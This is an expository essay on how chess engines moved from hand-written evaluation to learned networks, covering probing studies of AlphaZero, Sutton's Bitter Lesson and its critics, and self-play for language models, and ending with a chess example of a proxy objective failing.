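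They then trained a transformer, the type of network used in language models, with 270 million weights. It takes a position and one legal move, and estimates the chance of winning after that move. To play, the program does this for each legal move and picks the one with the highest estimate, without calculating the opponent's possible replies. In blitz games on Lichess, where each player has a few minutes, it reached a rating of 2895 against people, which is grandmaster level on that site. Against other programs it reached only 2299, so the first figure isn't comparable to engine ratings.

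Ruoss and colleagues also held a tournament on a scale of its own:

| Player | Searches ahead | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, move probabilities only | No | 1777 | 56.1% |
| Leela, move probabilities only | No | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Transformer trained on Stockfish's scores | No | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Leela, position values only | No | 2418 | 95.9% |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations per move | Yes | 2470 | 95.6% |
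| Stockfish 16, 50 milliseconds per legal move | Yes | 2711 | 99.8% |
| Leela, 400 simulations per move | Yes | 2858 | 99.6% |

The transformer was rated 412 Elo points below the Stockfish setting that had supplied its training scores, which means it would be expected to score about 9 percent against that setting. Part of the gap may come from the transformer's inputs, which leave out the earlier moves of the game. It therefore can't detect when a position is about to repeat, and the researchers had to add a workaround.

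Leela's team has since built stronger networks of the same type, designed for playing strength rather than for copying a search. In an example from *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), their largest network finds the only drawing move and recognises the resulting fortress without searching. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) describes another Leela network, BT4, as playing at grandmaster level from its move probabilities alone. The paper reports a 5–0 win against a player rated above 2100, but a strong master could easily do the same, so the match is weak evidence of grandmaster strength. Leela Chess Zero's *lc0 v0.32.0* release notes list options for choosing moves from either output of the network, so anyone can play against it this way.

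Search greatly improves even a good network. In the tournament, Leela's rating was 440 points higher with 400 simulations per move than in the better of its two results without search. That is nearly five times what Stockfish gained in August 2020 by replacing its hand-written evaluation, although the comparison is rough because the ratings come from such different tests.

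## What self-taught engines share with human chess knowledge

Stockfish became stronger when its developers replaced the terms that experts had supplied, but that result doesn't show why. The experts may have been mistaken about what matters in chess, or right about most of it but unaware of the rest. Or their description of the game may have been good but unnecessary for an engine that learns from enough games. AlphaZero is a good system for testing these explanations because it learned from the rules alone. If its network contains an idea from chess books, it found that idea by playing.

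### Reading a concept from a network

AlphaZero's network has no line of code labelled "king safety". When it evaluates a position, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, and a concept could be spread across many of them. Researchers can look for it with a probe, a very simple model that tries to calculate the concept from the activations:

1. They choose a concept that a program can compute for any position, such as the king-safety score in an old version of Stockfish.
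2. They run the network on many positions and record one layer's activations next to the correct value of the concept.
3. They fit a weight for each activation so that the weighted sum comes as close as possible to the correct value. The network itself doesn't change.
4. They test the probe on new positions.

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, used this method to look for the evaluation terms of Stockfish 8 and 116 concepts of their own, such as pins and forks. The team, which included Vladimir Kramnik, world champion from 2000 to 2007, fitted each probe to as many as 100,000 positions from human games. Each of the network's 20 main layers has 16,384 activations, so they penalised probes for using many of them. They repeated this for every layer and at many points in a training run of a million updates, to find where and when each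 concept became readable.

For a concept with a numerical value, the probe's score is

r² = 1 − (squared error of the probe) / (squared error of always guessing the average)

A perfect probe scores 1, and one that does no better than guessing the average scores 0. Probes can score high on some concepts, such as the number of rooks, simply because those concepts are easy to read from the board the network receives. McGrath and colleagues therefore also fitted probes to that input and to an untrained network. If probes of the trained network score much higher than these other probes, training has made the concept easier to read.

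Even then, the probe has found only a correlation. The network may be tracking something that usually accompanies the concept, or it may hold the information without using it to choose a move. The usual remedy is to change one concept and leave everything else alone, but this is hard in chess. The longer preprint by McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) gives the example of a queen that shields its own king from attack. Moving the queen out of danger would put the king in check, so two concepts would change at once.

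A low score is ambiguous too. The information may be spread over more activations than the penalty allows, or stored in a form that a weighted sum can't extract. Stockfish's value for threats also depends on how serious it rates each one, so AlphaZero may detect the same threats but weigh them differently.

### What the probes found

The network contained many of the human concepts. After 64,000 updates, a probe halfway through it could predict Stockfish 8's total score with an r² above 0.75. Other probes could detect whether a side was in check, whether it could capture the enemy queen, and whether its opponent was threatening checkmate on the next move. Detecting a checkmate threat requires looking one move ahead, so the network had apparently learned to do a little of the calculation that the search normally does.

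McGrath and colleagues also examined the positions where the probe for Stockfish's total score was least accurate. In 12 of them, the probe rated White's position much higher than Stockfish did, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen, often halfway through an exchange of queens. Stockfish's evaluation function can ignore such captures because a quiescence search plays them out first. AlphaZero's search can stop in the middle of an exchange, so its network has to take them into account. These errors therefore reflect a difference in how the two engines divide work between search and evaluation, not necessarily a difference in chess knowledge.

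Some concepts were hard or impossible to read from the network's activations, and a disproportionate number of these involved pawns. One was the number of pawns on squares of the same colour as a bishop, which players use to judge whether the bishop is bad. The cause may be the penalty on probes that use many activations, since there are usually more pawns on the board than other pieces and a probe must use more activations to track them.

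Threats could be read from the early layers of AlphaZero's trained network, but much less so from the later ones. Stockfish's material score, which adjusts the piece count for features of the position, followed the same pattern late in training. AlphaZero may use these quantities as intermediate steps and then discard them, or combine them into something more complicated. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) found a similar decline in the transformer that Ruoss and colleagues had trained to imitate Stockfish. Concepts such as control of the centre could be read with up to 85 percent accuracy from early layers, but only 50 to 65 percent from deeper ones. Researchers still mostly cannot explain what these networks do after recognising the familiar features.

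### The order in which AlphaZero learned

McGrath and colleagues looked for concepts related to AlphaZero's judgment of who was winning. They fitted a formula that predicted the network's value output from six of Stockfish's evaluation terms. Material and space gained detectable weights first, after 2,000 training updates. King safety, threats and mobility followed after 8,000, but their weights did not become large until about 32,000. The sixth term, for imbalances between the two sides' pieces, never mattered much.

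Kramnik reached similar conclusions by studying games between versions of AlphaZero, before seeing any of these results. The version with 32,000 updates won all 100 games against the one with 16,000, which evaluated material poorly in complicated exchanges. The 64,000-update version then beat the 32,000 version with 79 wins, 20 draws and one loss, mainly because it evaluated king safety better. By 128,000 updates, AlphaZero was much better at predicting which attacks would succeed. Human beginners also learn the values of the pieces first.

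AlphaZero's openings developed less like human ones. McGrath and colleagues measured the variety of first moves by their entropy in bits. Raising 2 to that power gives the number of equally likely moves that would be just as varied:

| | Entropy in bits | Equivalent number of first moves |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded human games, 1400–1800 | 0.33 | 1.3 |
| Top human games, end of the 20th century | 1.87 | 3.7 |
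| AlphaZero before training | 4.32 | 20 |
| AlphaZero after a million updates | 2.86 | 7.3 |

People began almost every early game by advancing the king's pawn two squares and added alternatives over the centuries, while AlphaZero started with all 20 legal first moves and narrowed them down. The comparison is uneven because only 135 games represent the first four centuries, and their players already knew the game well, whereas AlphaZero's record includes its time as a beginner. Random moves in AlphaZero's training games also keep the probability of poor openings above zero.

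AlphaZero's preferred moves could also differ between training runs. In the Ruy Lopez opening, Black can choose the Berlin Defence or a move of the a-pawn. Two of four runs gave the Berlin a probability of about 90 percent, while the other two strongly preferred the pawn move. This split fits the current opinion among players that the two moves are about equally good.

In *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues, 2020), Kramnik recalls that engines of the 1990s rated the endgame arising from the Berlin Defence as about a pawn better for White. He trusted human judgment instead and played the defence against Kasparov in their 2000 world championship match. Modern engines evaluate most of the resulting positions as equal. Kramnik understood something that the older engines' hand-written evaluation functions did not capture.

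### The value of a knight

Piece values allow a more exact comparison. Tomašev and colleagues took 10,000 fast games that AlphaZero had played against itself and fitted a formula that predicted the result from nothing but the difference in the number of each piece. Dividing the weights by the weight of a pawn gives values on the traditional scale. They did the same for versions of AlphaZero trained under altered rules:

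| | Pawn | Knight | Bishop | Rook | Queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional values | 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 9 |
| AlphaZero, ordinary chess | 1 | 3.05 | 3.33 | 5.63 | 9.5 |
| AlphaZero, no castling | 1 | 2.97 | 3.13 | 5.02 | 9.49 |
| AlphaZero, pawns can advance two squares at any time | 1 | 2.25 | 2.46 | 3.58 | 7.12 |
| AlphaZero, pawns can also move sideways | 1 | 1.80 | 1.98 | 2.99 | 5.92 |

For ordinary chess, the learned piece values are close to the ones beginners memorise. The bishop even has a slightly higher value than the knight, which matches the view of many strong players. Tomašev and colleagues warn against treating the decimals as definitive, because AlphaZero's games are less varied than human games and usually longer. The values are also averages, and a knight may be worth much more or less than three pawns in a particular position.

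The last two rows show how much the traditional values depend on the rules. If pawns can move sideways, a player who gives up a knight for two pawns comes out ahead, by 2 to 1.8. An engine with Shannon's values would count the same exchange as a loss of one pawn. Nobody had mastered the new game, so no expert could have supplied the right numbers. AlphaZero needed only the new rules and another round of training to learn them.

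### Looking for ideas that people lack

McGrath and colleagues' probes could find only concepts that someone had already defined. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched for concepts without defining them first, then tested whether grandmasters could learn them.

They started with positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves. The right choice in such a position probably depends on something AlphaZero learned late in training. For each position, the search provides a line that AlphaZero prefers and several that it rejects. The researchers looked for a set of weights on the network's activations, like those of a probe, that gave the preferred line a higher score than the rejected ones at every step. They used as few weights as they could. If the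 preferred plan gradually builds up something that the others lack, the weights should measure it, whatever it is. (To find plans that prevent something, they reversed the comparison.)

Many of the results were well-known ideas or applied to only one position, so the researchers used two filters.

The first stage tested whether another program could learn the concept. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20 percent of the positions illustrating the concept. The researchers trained it on some of these positions and tested it on the rest. This stage eliminated 97.6 percent of the candidate concepts. Students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved much less, so the gain didn't come only from having a stronger teacher.

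The second filter tested whether each concept was new. The researchers tried to reconstruct each concept's weights from the main patterns of activations in grandmasters' games, and then from those in AlphaZero's games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games always gave the more accurate reconstruction. This removed 27.1 percent of the remaining candidates, so 17 or 18 out of every 1,000 passed both filters. A concept that passes is unusual in the grandmaster games they sampled, but grandmasters may still know it.

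Four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles, then worked through puzzles on three or four concepts each. They solved one set, studied AlphaZero's lines for those puzzles, and tried a new set on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
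|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they improved from 25 percent to 47 percent. Scores rose for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and fell for 2. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error (the uncertainty due to chance) of 0.12. But the results vary so much between concepts that the standard error should be at least 0.3, so the improvement is less certain than the published figure suggests.

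The study also had no control group of grandmasters. The researchers compared their student networks with others trained on random positions, but didn't ask any grandmasters to study random positions, so the participants may simply have learned to look for moves that seem unnatural. The second set of puzzles may also have been easier, although the researchers divided the puzzles at random. The player who began with no correct answers gained the most, which could easily happen by chance. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept, which seems right.

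One of the puzzles illustrates what the grandmasters were learning. The grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moves the bishop to g5, provoking Black to advance a pawn to h6, and then retreats it to e3. Several moves later, White gives up the queen for a bishop and a knight, a loss of three points by the traditional count, but has the better position because the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king exposed. The same sacrifice would lose if that pawn were still on its original square.

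Provoking a weakness, developing pieces and attacking an exposed king are all standard advice, but combining them in this position by sacrificing a queen was unfamiliar. Schut and colleagues suggest that people develop fixed expectations about which ideas suit which positions, while AlphaZero puts less emphasis on material and switches more readily from one side of the board to the other.

It is still hard to put such ideas into words. *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (2026) tested eight language models' explanations of engine moves. A useful explanation should name an idea that separates good positions from bad ones in continuations the model hasn't seen. The models often named superficial features that failed this test. The paper proposes BinProp, a method that finds reusable ideas without further training and uses them to explain moves. An idea that passes the test may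 still not be why the engine chose the move.

### What players have learned from engines

Players could learn from AlphaZero's games without anyone analysing its activations. Matthew Sadler and Natasha Regan's 2019 book *Game Changer* described its typical plans. Schut and colleagues note that people have picked out patterns from its games by hand, but that researchers have only begun to ask whether players are adopting its ideas. It is hard to say how much this changed elite chess, because top players also prepare with Stockfish and Leela. A grandmaster who uses one of AlphaZero's typical plans may have got the idea from any of these engines or from another player.

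The influence is easier to see in Go. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, and its move 37 in the second game surprised both Lee and the commentators. Professionals have since taken up openings that Go programs favour. The best-known is the early 3-3 invasion, in which a player places a stone inside a corner that the opponent has just begun to claim. Teachers used to discourage it because it gives the opponent a strong position facing the centre. Professionals now play it routinely, much as backgammon experts adopted TD-Gammon's opening move. But players can copy a move without understanding why it works, so the invasion's popularity doesn't show how much they have learned.

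Stockfish no longer needs a term for king safety, but teachers and researchers still use traditional evaluation terms like this one. A coach can use it to explain what a student is missing. *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (2026) studied when a program should step in to help a player, and used traditional terms to describe the positions the program chose. An exposed enemy king was strongly associated with help for weaker players but not for stronger ones, perhaps because stronger players can finish the attack themselves.

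### True in general, hard to write as code

AlphaZero rediscovered much of what human experts already believed about chess. Its network learned about material before king safety, arrived at nearly the traditional piece values, and settled on openings that grandmasters already trusted. The overlap may look larger than it is, because McGrath and colleagues searched mostly for human concepts, in positions from human games. Still, so much agreement would be surprising if the experts had misunderstood the game.

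Programmers had trouble turning this knowledge into fixed rules. A grandmaster who teaches that a queen is worth nine points knows that there are exceptions and can often recognise one during a game. As Berliner had pointed out, a written rule covers only the exceptions its author thought of. In the puzzle with the queen sacrifice, the sacrifice works or fails depending on whether a single pawn has moved one square.

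## Do general methods always overtake human knowledge?

Berliner's complaint about written rules concerned chess, but Richard Sutton made a broader one about all of AI. Sutton helped found reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn more of some reward, as AlphaZero did. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods that exploit computing power work best in the end, by a large margin.

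### Sutton's argument

The reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Computing keeps getting cheaper, so a researcher who waits a little longer than a typical project lasts will have far more of it.
2. Search and learning can make use of almost any amount of computing.
3. Building in human knowledge helps at first, but the gains level off.
4. It can then hold the program back, because it takes time away from work on general methods and makes the program harder to scale up.
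5. The breakthrough eventually comes from people who relied on search and learning instead.

Chess is Sutton's first example, followed by Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In a speech-recognition competition in the 1970s, programs based on knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract lost to statistical programs that did much more calculation.

Sutton also advises researchers to stop building in what people have discovered and to build only methods that can make discoveries. The history alone doesn't fully support this advice, which also assumes that computing will keep getting cheaper and that the researcher can wait. Sutton accepts that with a fixed amount of computing, human knowledge would be one of the few ways to improve a program. Deep Blue's team was close to that situation, with 15 months between its two matches against Kasparov, and spent most of that time on evaluation.

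The history of chess fits some of these steps better than others. Botvinnik's PIONEER is a good example of knowledge getting in the way. But Sutton describes Deep Blue's 1997 victory as a win for deep search over human understanding, even though Deep Blue also relied on a great deal of expert chess knowledge.

Stockfish was still getting stronger when a network replaced its hand-written evaluation, so that evaluation had not clearly leveled off. The old evaluation also helped to train the network. Sutton was right that learning would overtake hand-written evaluation, but there is little sign here that the knowledge had been an obstacle.

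### Is search a kind of built-in knowledge?

DeepMind had described AlphaGo Zero as starting "tabula rasa", or as a blank slate. Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, disputed this by writing cognition as a function of four things:

cognition = f(a, r, k, e)

Here a, r and k stand for built-in algorithms, representations and knowledge, and e stands for experience. A true blank slate would have no r or k and very little a. AlphaZero started with much more, including its tree search and a convolutional network, which looks for the same small patterns everywhere on the board. Its builders also made choices to suit each game. AlphaGo Zero's training used rotated and reflected Go positions, which would have been harmful in chess, where pawns move in only one direction.

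Marcus compared these programs with DeepMind's 2015 Atari player, which was much closer to a blank slate. It received only the screen pixels, the score and the possible joystick moves, with no tree search and no rules. DeepMind had not shown that it could play Go, and Marcus inferred that AlphaGo Zero owed part of its strength to the extra structure. DeepMind's own measurements support this, since both search and the type of network made a large difference to AlphaGo Zero's rating.

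Tree search is a general method, not knowledge specific to chess. It would work just as well under rules that made doubled pawns an advantage, and AlphaZero used the same search for Go and shogi. Sutton names search as one of the two methods that make best use of computing, so building it into AlphaZero follows his advice. Marcus's paper is therefore a good argument against calling AlphaZero "tabula rasa" but a weaker one against Sutton's view.

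The remaining disagreement is about where to draw the line between a general method and knowledge about the world. AlphaZero's search reverses the sign of a value at each ply, which builds in the fact that the two players want opposite results. Sutton tells researchers not to build in ideas about space, symmetries or multiple agents, yet he allows that modern computer vision relies on convolution, which builds in an assumption about space. Asking how many tasks an assumption fits seems more useful than trying to draw this line. Thousands of games fit the assumption that what one side wins the other loses, far more than fit the chess principle that doubled pawns are weak.

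Marcus also expected that a program for both board games and Atari would need more built-in machinery than either existing program had. MuZero, which appeared nearly two years later, handled both with one algorithm, and its search had less built in than AlphaZero's because it didn't use the game's rules. Another of his criticisms has held up better. He argued that a person who knows Go can play on a larger board or try to lose on purpose, whereas AlphaZero would need retraining. Tomašev and colleagues had to retrain it for each altered set of chess rules.

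### Where the human work goes, and what it costs

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within about a week. *A Better Lesson* argued that learning systems need as much human ingenuity as before, but that people now use it to design the network, plan its training and label the examples. Brooks called it "sleight of hand" to say that AI succeeds without people.

Brooks is right that people still do the work, since Stockfish's developers still design most of its search. But the kind of expertise has changed. Joel Benjamin had to understand chess to help Deep Blue, while Yu Nasu, the inventor of NNUE, had to understand how to run a network efficiently on an ordinary processor. Work on general tools can also be easier to reuse than chess knowledge. Programmers adapted Nasu's design from shogi to chess with few changes.

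Brooks also wanted researchers to count the full cost of a solution, including computing and energy. Only very large companies could afford to train many of the networks of 2019. Some computer architects thought that the time for a chip's computing power to double had grown from one year to twenty. The computers in a self-driving car needed about 2,500 watts, compared with 20 for a human brain.

Brooks has a point about computation, since AlphaZero used thousands of chips in training. Training Stockfish's networks seems to take much less, but many of the training scores came from Leela, and volunteers had already supplied the computing for Leela's games. However, anyone can copy a trained network almost for free, and building in expert knowledge took a lot of work too. The case for built-in knowledge is stronger for a small robot that has to learn a rare task on little power than for a chess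 engine with millions of users.

### Separating hardware from software

Faster computers explain only part of the progress in chess. In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013), which covers chess among other fields, Katja Grace found that better algorithms had contributed roughly 50 to 100 percent as much as better hardware.

In *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), Michael Hippke estimated that Stockfish, which then still had its hand-written evaluation, would have reached Deep Blue's level on a 486 desktop computer from 1994. Deep Blue itself needed 480 special chips in 1997. Hippke estimated that modern software was equivalent to about a hundredfold increase in computing power, or ten years of hardware progress. People had written the rules and evaluation terms behind that gain, so Sutton's history leaves out a large human contribution.

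Stockfish's own tests measure only the software's contribution, because both versions run on the same machine for the same time. In these tests, the first network added about 90 Elo points. An extra ply of search was worth about 240 points to older programs and took at least six times as much computing. Doubling such a program's speed therefore added at most 0.39 of a ply, or about 93 points, which is close to the network's gain. Stockfish itself would probably have gained less from doubled speed, because top engines draw so many of their games.

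These comparisons leave out the computing that went into finding the better software. Volunteers' machines played roughly a billion games for Fishtest in one year. Even at half a minute per game, that would take a single processor more than 900 years. Programmers supplied the ideas, and this computing sorted the few good ones from the rest. So the comparisons can show how much strength came from a faster machine during the game, but not how much of the rest came from human insight.

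### Better algorithms

A better algorithm can improve a program without adding computing power or knowledge of the subject. With perfect move order, alpha-beta pruning reduces the work of a six-ply chess search by a factor of about 21,000, roughly the same gain as doubling the computer's speed 14 times. The idea is not specific to chess, although ordering the moves well takes some chess knowledge.

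Such improvements have mattered at least as much outside chess. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Anthropic, discussed the progress of language models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). These neural networks learn to predict text and can then carry out many kinds of task. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including some that set new records, and that Kaplan credits rapid algorithmic progress. However, Vladimir Nesov pointed out in a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) that the very strongest models may have used more.

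Kaplan's account suggests that progress doesn't come simply from ever larger training runs, but it doesn't support a return to rules written by experts. A better network design or training method helps a model learn more from each operation, whether the subject is chemistry or French. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, Kaplan still considers computing perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because researchers need it for experiments, for generating training data and for reinforcement learning. Computing helps people find better algorithms, much as it does with Fishtest.

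The contributions of algorithms and computing may not even be separable. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many innovations help little or even hurt in small training runs but become valuable in large ones. In an example with made-up numbers, one network design makes a small run 1.1 times as efficient and a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. A researcher who could do only the small run might never adopt it. Hippke found something similar in chess, where neural-network engines lost more strength on slow machines than traditional engines did. Sutton recommends methods that gain from more computing, but people still have to invent them.

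### Language models and human text

Language models are the hardest case for Sutton's thesis. AlphaZero never saw a human game, but a language model starts with pretraining, in which it learns to predict enormous amounts of text, most of it written by people. In the reinforcement learning that follows, the model attempts tasks and receives a reward when it does well.

However, a general method extracted that knowledge from data, and nobody wrote it into the model as rules. Sutton praised the same approach in speech recognition. Language models support his advice about how a system should get its knowledge. They are also the best reason to doubt that a system should start without human knowledge, since no program that began with random weights and learned only from its own experience has come close to their range.

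Kaplan's figures help separate the two stages of training. Pretraining loss measures how poorly a model predicts text, so a lower number is better. The capability score is Anthropic's internal index, which combines many tests. 机器之心 gives these values for Anthropic's models and for those of its competitor OpenAI:

| Model | Developer | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 0.279 | 130 |
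| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | Anthropic | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | OpenAI | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | OpenAI | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | 0.876 | 137 |

The two companies' losses aren't comparable, because each measures loss on its own texts, and Anthropic tested its own models under more favourable settings. Within each company, though, capability rose by 10 to 22 points while the loss hardly changed. Kaplan attributes such gains to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower. Similarly, in DeepMind's Go experiment, the network that was better at predicting professionals' moves lost to the one trained by self-play.

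Every model in the table was nevertheless first trained on human text. Reinforcement learning built on that pretraining without replacing it. It also created new work for people, as Brooks would have expected. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, and each needs tasks and a way to score them.

### The era of experience

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, expects experience to become far more important than human text. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, argue that imitation can reproduce human abilities but probably can't go beyond them in fields such as mathematics and science. They want future systems to differ from language models in four ways:

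- They would learn continuously over months or years, instead of starting afresh with each conversation.
- They would act on the world directly, for example by running experiments, as well as exchanging text with people.
- Their rewards would come from the measured consequences of their actions. At present, a person often judges an answer before anyone has tried it.
- They would plan by predicting those consequences and could develop ways of reasoning that people don't use.

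The argument about rewards is the most persuasive. If an expert has to approve each action in advance, the system can't learn a strategy that the expert undervalues. A grandmaster asked to rate AlphaZero's moves might well have marked down the bishop move to g5, since the bishop retreats on the next turn. AlphaZero learned the move's value because playing it won games.

Silver and Sutton's main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that proves theorems in a formal language that a computer can check. It started with about 100,000 proofs by human mathematicians, then generated 100 million more by working with the proof checker. It reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

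Their other premise, that progress from human data was already slowing, has held up less well. It fit Anthropic's figures when they wrote in April 2025, because the pretraining loss had stayed at 0.279 from June 2024 to February 2025. But the loss had fallen to 0.250 by April 2026, and Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model, lowered it to 0.237. Radar Digital notes that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that OpenAI's loss had been falling four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than in 2022–2025. Pretraining was plainly still improving, though some of the improvement may come from better algorithms or machine-written training text, so these figures don't show how much more models can learn from human text.

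Both men have since started companies. Silver's, Ineffable Intelligence in London, aims to build superintelligence by reinforcement learning. Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* that it raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion, Europe's largest first funding round at the time. The company calls its planned systems "superlearners" (Adshead, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power*). The funding is evidence of what investors expect, not of whether the method works.

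Sutton founded Oak Lab with a former student, Khurram Javed. According to *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026), he wants an AI that learns in real time on about 20 watts, the same figure Brooks gave for the human brain. In Sequoia Capital's interview *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton estimates that language models represent about a quarter of intelligence. He and Javed call synthetic data (machine-generated training examples) "a big mistake". They believe the world is vastly more complicated than any simulator, so a system must keep correcting its picture of the world. Their view is an argument against copying AlphaZero too closely, because AlphaZero learned entirely from simulated games and stopped learning when its training ended.

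### A language model that sets its own problems

Some researchers have tried to give language models something closer to AlphaZero's self-play. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, had one model invent programming problems and solve them, with no problems or answers from people during this stage of training. Each problem involves a short program, an input and the resulting output, and the model has to work out one of the three from the others. For example, it might have to predict the output of a program that sorts a list and removes duplicates. The training repeats these steps:

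1. The model proposes a problem, after seeing some of its earlier ones and an instruction to make something different.
2. Python runs the program, which confirms that it works and supplies the correct output.
3. The model tries to solve the problem, and Python checks the answer.
4. The model receives one reward for solving problems and another for proposing useful ones, and the training adjusts its weights to earn more of both.

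The reward for proposing a problem depends on r, the share of attempts in which the model solves it. The reward is 0 if the model always or never solves the problem, and 1 − r otherwise. This gives the highest reward to problems the model can only just solve: one success in eight attempts yields 0.875, compared with 0.5 for four. Zhao and colleagues, however, describe the formula as favouring problems of moderate difficulty.

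The Absolute Zero models practised only on programs but also improved at mathematics. One model with 7 billion weights gained an average of 10.9 percentage points on mathematics tests, and a version specialised in programming gained 15.2. Programming models that other teams had trained by reinforcement learning on human-selected problems gained only 0.65 points in mathematics. Averaged over mathematics and programming, the best Absolute Zero model scored 1.8 points higher than earlier models of its kind, which had learned from tens of thousands of human-selected examples.

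"Zero data" applies only to this last stage. The training started from existing models such as Qwen, which had already learned Python, English and a lot of mathematics in pretraining. People also chose the three types of problem and designed the rewards. A network with random weights could hardly have written a valid Python program, whereas AlphaZero could pick legal moves at random from the start. In the programming versions, overall gains rose from 5.7 points with 3 billion weights to 10.2 with 7 billion and 13.2 with 14 billion. This fits the idea that self-play builds on what pretraining supplies, although larger networks may simply learn better.

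### What chess had that other tasks lack

General methods overtook expert knowledge in chess under unusually good conditions. A program that follows the rules of chess simulates it exactly. Games could be generated quickly, and AlphaZero played more than 1,300 per second during training. The rules determined the result of each game. The program could always play a copy of itself, which gave it an opponent of equal strength.

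An equal opponent matters because a beginner who loses every game to a master learns little about which moves were better. When a program plays a copy of itself, either side can win, and its opponent improves as it does. Absolute Zero has no opponent, so Zhao and colleagues rewarded the model for proposing problems of suitable difficulty.

| Task | Exact simulator | Cheap attempts | Unambiguous result | Source of suitable difficulty |
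|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Yes | Yes | Yes | A copy of the program |
| Formal proofs | Yes, the proof checker | Yes | Yes | A supply of theorems to prove |
| Short programs | Yes, Python | Yes | Yes | The model's own proposals |
| Advice on long-term health | No | No | Only in part | None |

Some other features of chess turned out not to be essential to self-play. Marcus thought AlphaZero's success might be limited to games without chance or hidden information. But self-play has also worked in backgammon, which has dice, and Silver and Sutton list successes in poker and Stratego, where players can't see everything. They acknowledge, though, that this kind of learning did not carry over from simulators with a clear reward to open-ended real-world problems.

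The health assistant in the last row is one of their own proposals. Its rewards would be based on signals such as a user's resting heart rate, sleep and activity. If each piece of advice took a month to evaluate, matching AlphaZero's 44 million games would require about 3.7 million users for a year. Unlike a lost training game, bad advice would also harm someone. And if a user asks to become fitter, somebody still has to decide how to weigh an hour of sleep against a lower heart rate.

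## The goal of the game and the problem of specifying values

How to weigh sleep against heart rate is a question about ends, the things a person wants for their own sake. Knowing that a rook is worth five pawns is knowledge of means. It helps a player reach checkmate and would be useless in a game where checkmate didn't win. Chess separates ends from means unusually cleanly. Its rules state the ends in a few lines, while knowledge of the means fills many books. Checkmate wins, and stalemate, where the player to move is not in check but has no legal move, is a draw.

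Nearly everything experts gave Deep Blue, including its 8,000 features and its opening books, was knowledge of how to win. AlphaZero learned its own substitutes for that knowledge through self-play, but it depended completely on its builders to specify the goal. If they had swapped the scores for winning and losing, it would have learned to get itself checkmated, and another 44 million games of self-play would not have revealed the mistake. Samuel's program could have learned give-away checkers in the same way.

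### How a proxy fails in chess

Material is a proxy for winning, a measurable stand-in for the real objective. Suppose it is White's move in this position:

- White has a king on g1, a queen on c4, a knight on h6 and pawns on f2, g2 and h2.
- Black has a king on h8, a queen on a5, a rook on a8 and pawns on a7, g7 and h7.

With the usual piece values, White has 15 points and Black has 17. An engine that searches two plies and then counts material would score two of White's checks like this:

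| White's move | Black's only legal reply | Material count |
|---|---|---|
| Queen to g8 | Rook takes queen | 6 − 17 = −11 |
| Knight to f7 | King to g8 | 15 − 17 = −2 |

White has nothing to capture, so no move scores better than −2, and the engine rejects the queen move because it scores nine points lower. A quiescence search barely helps, because White's knight takes the rook and Black's king takes the knight, which leaves White at −9. But once the rook has taken the queen, White can checkmate by moving the knight to f7. Black's own rook and pawns fill every square next to the king, and no black piece can capture the knight.

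An engine that searches one ply deeper finds this win. The line now ends in a result defined by the rules, so the material count no longer matters.

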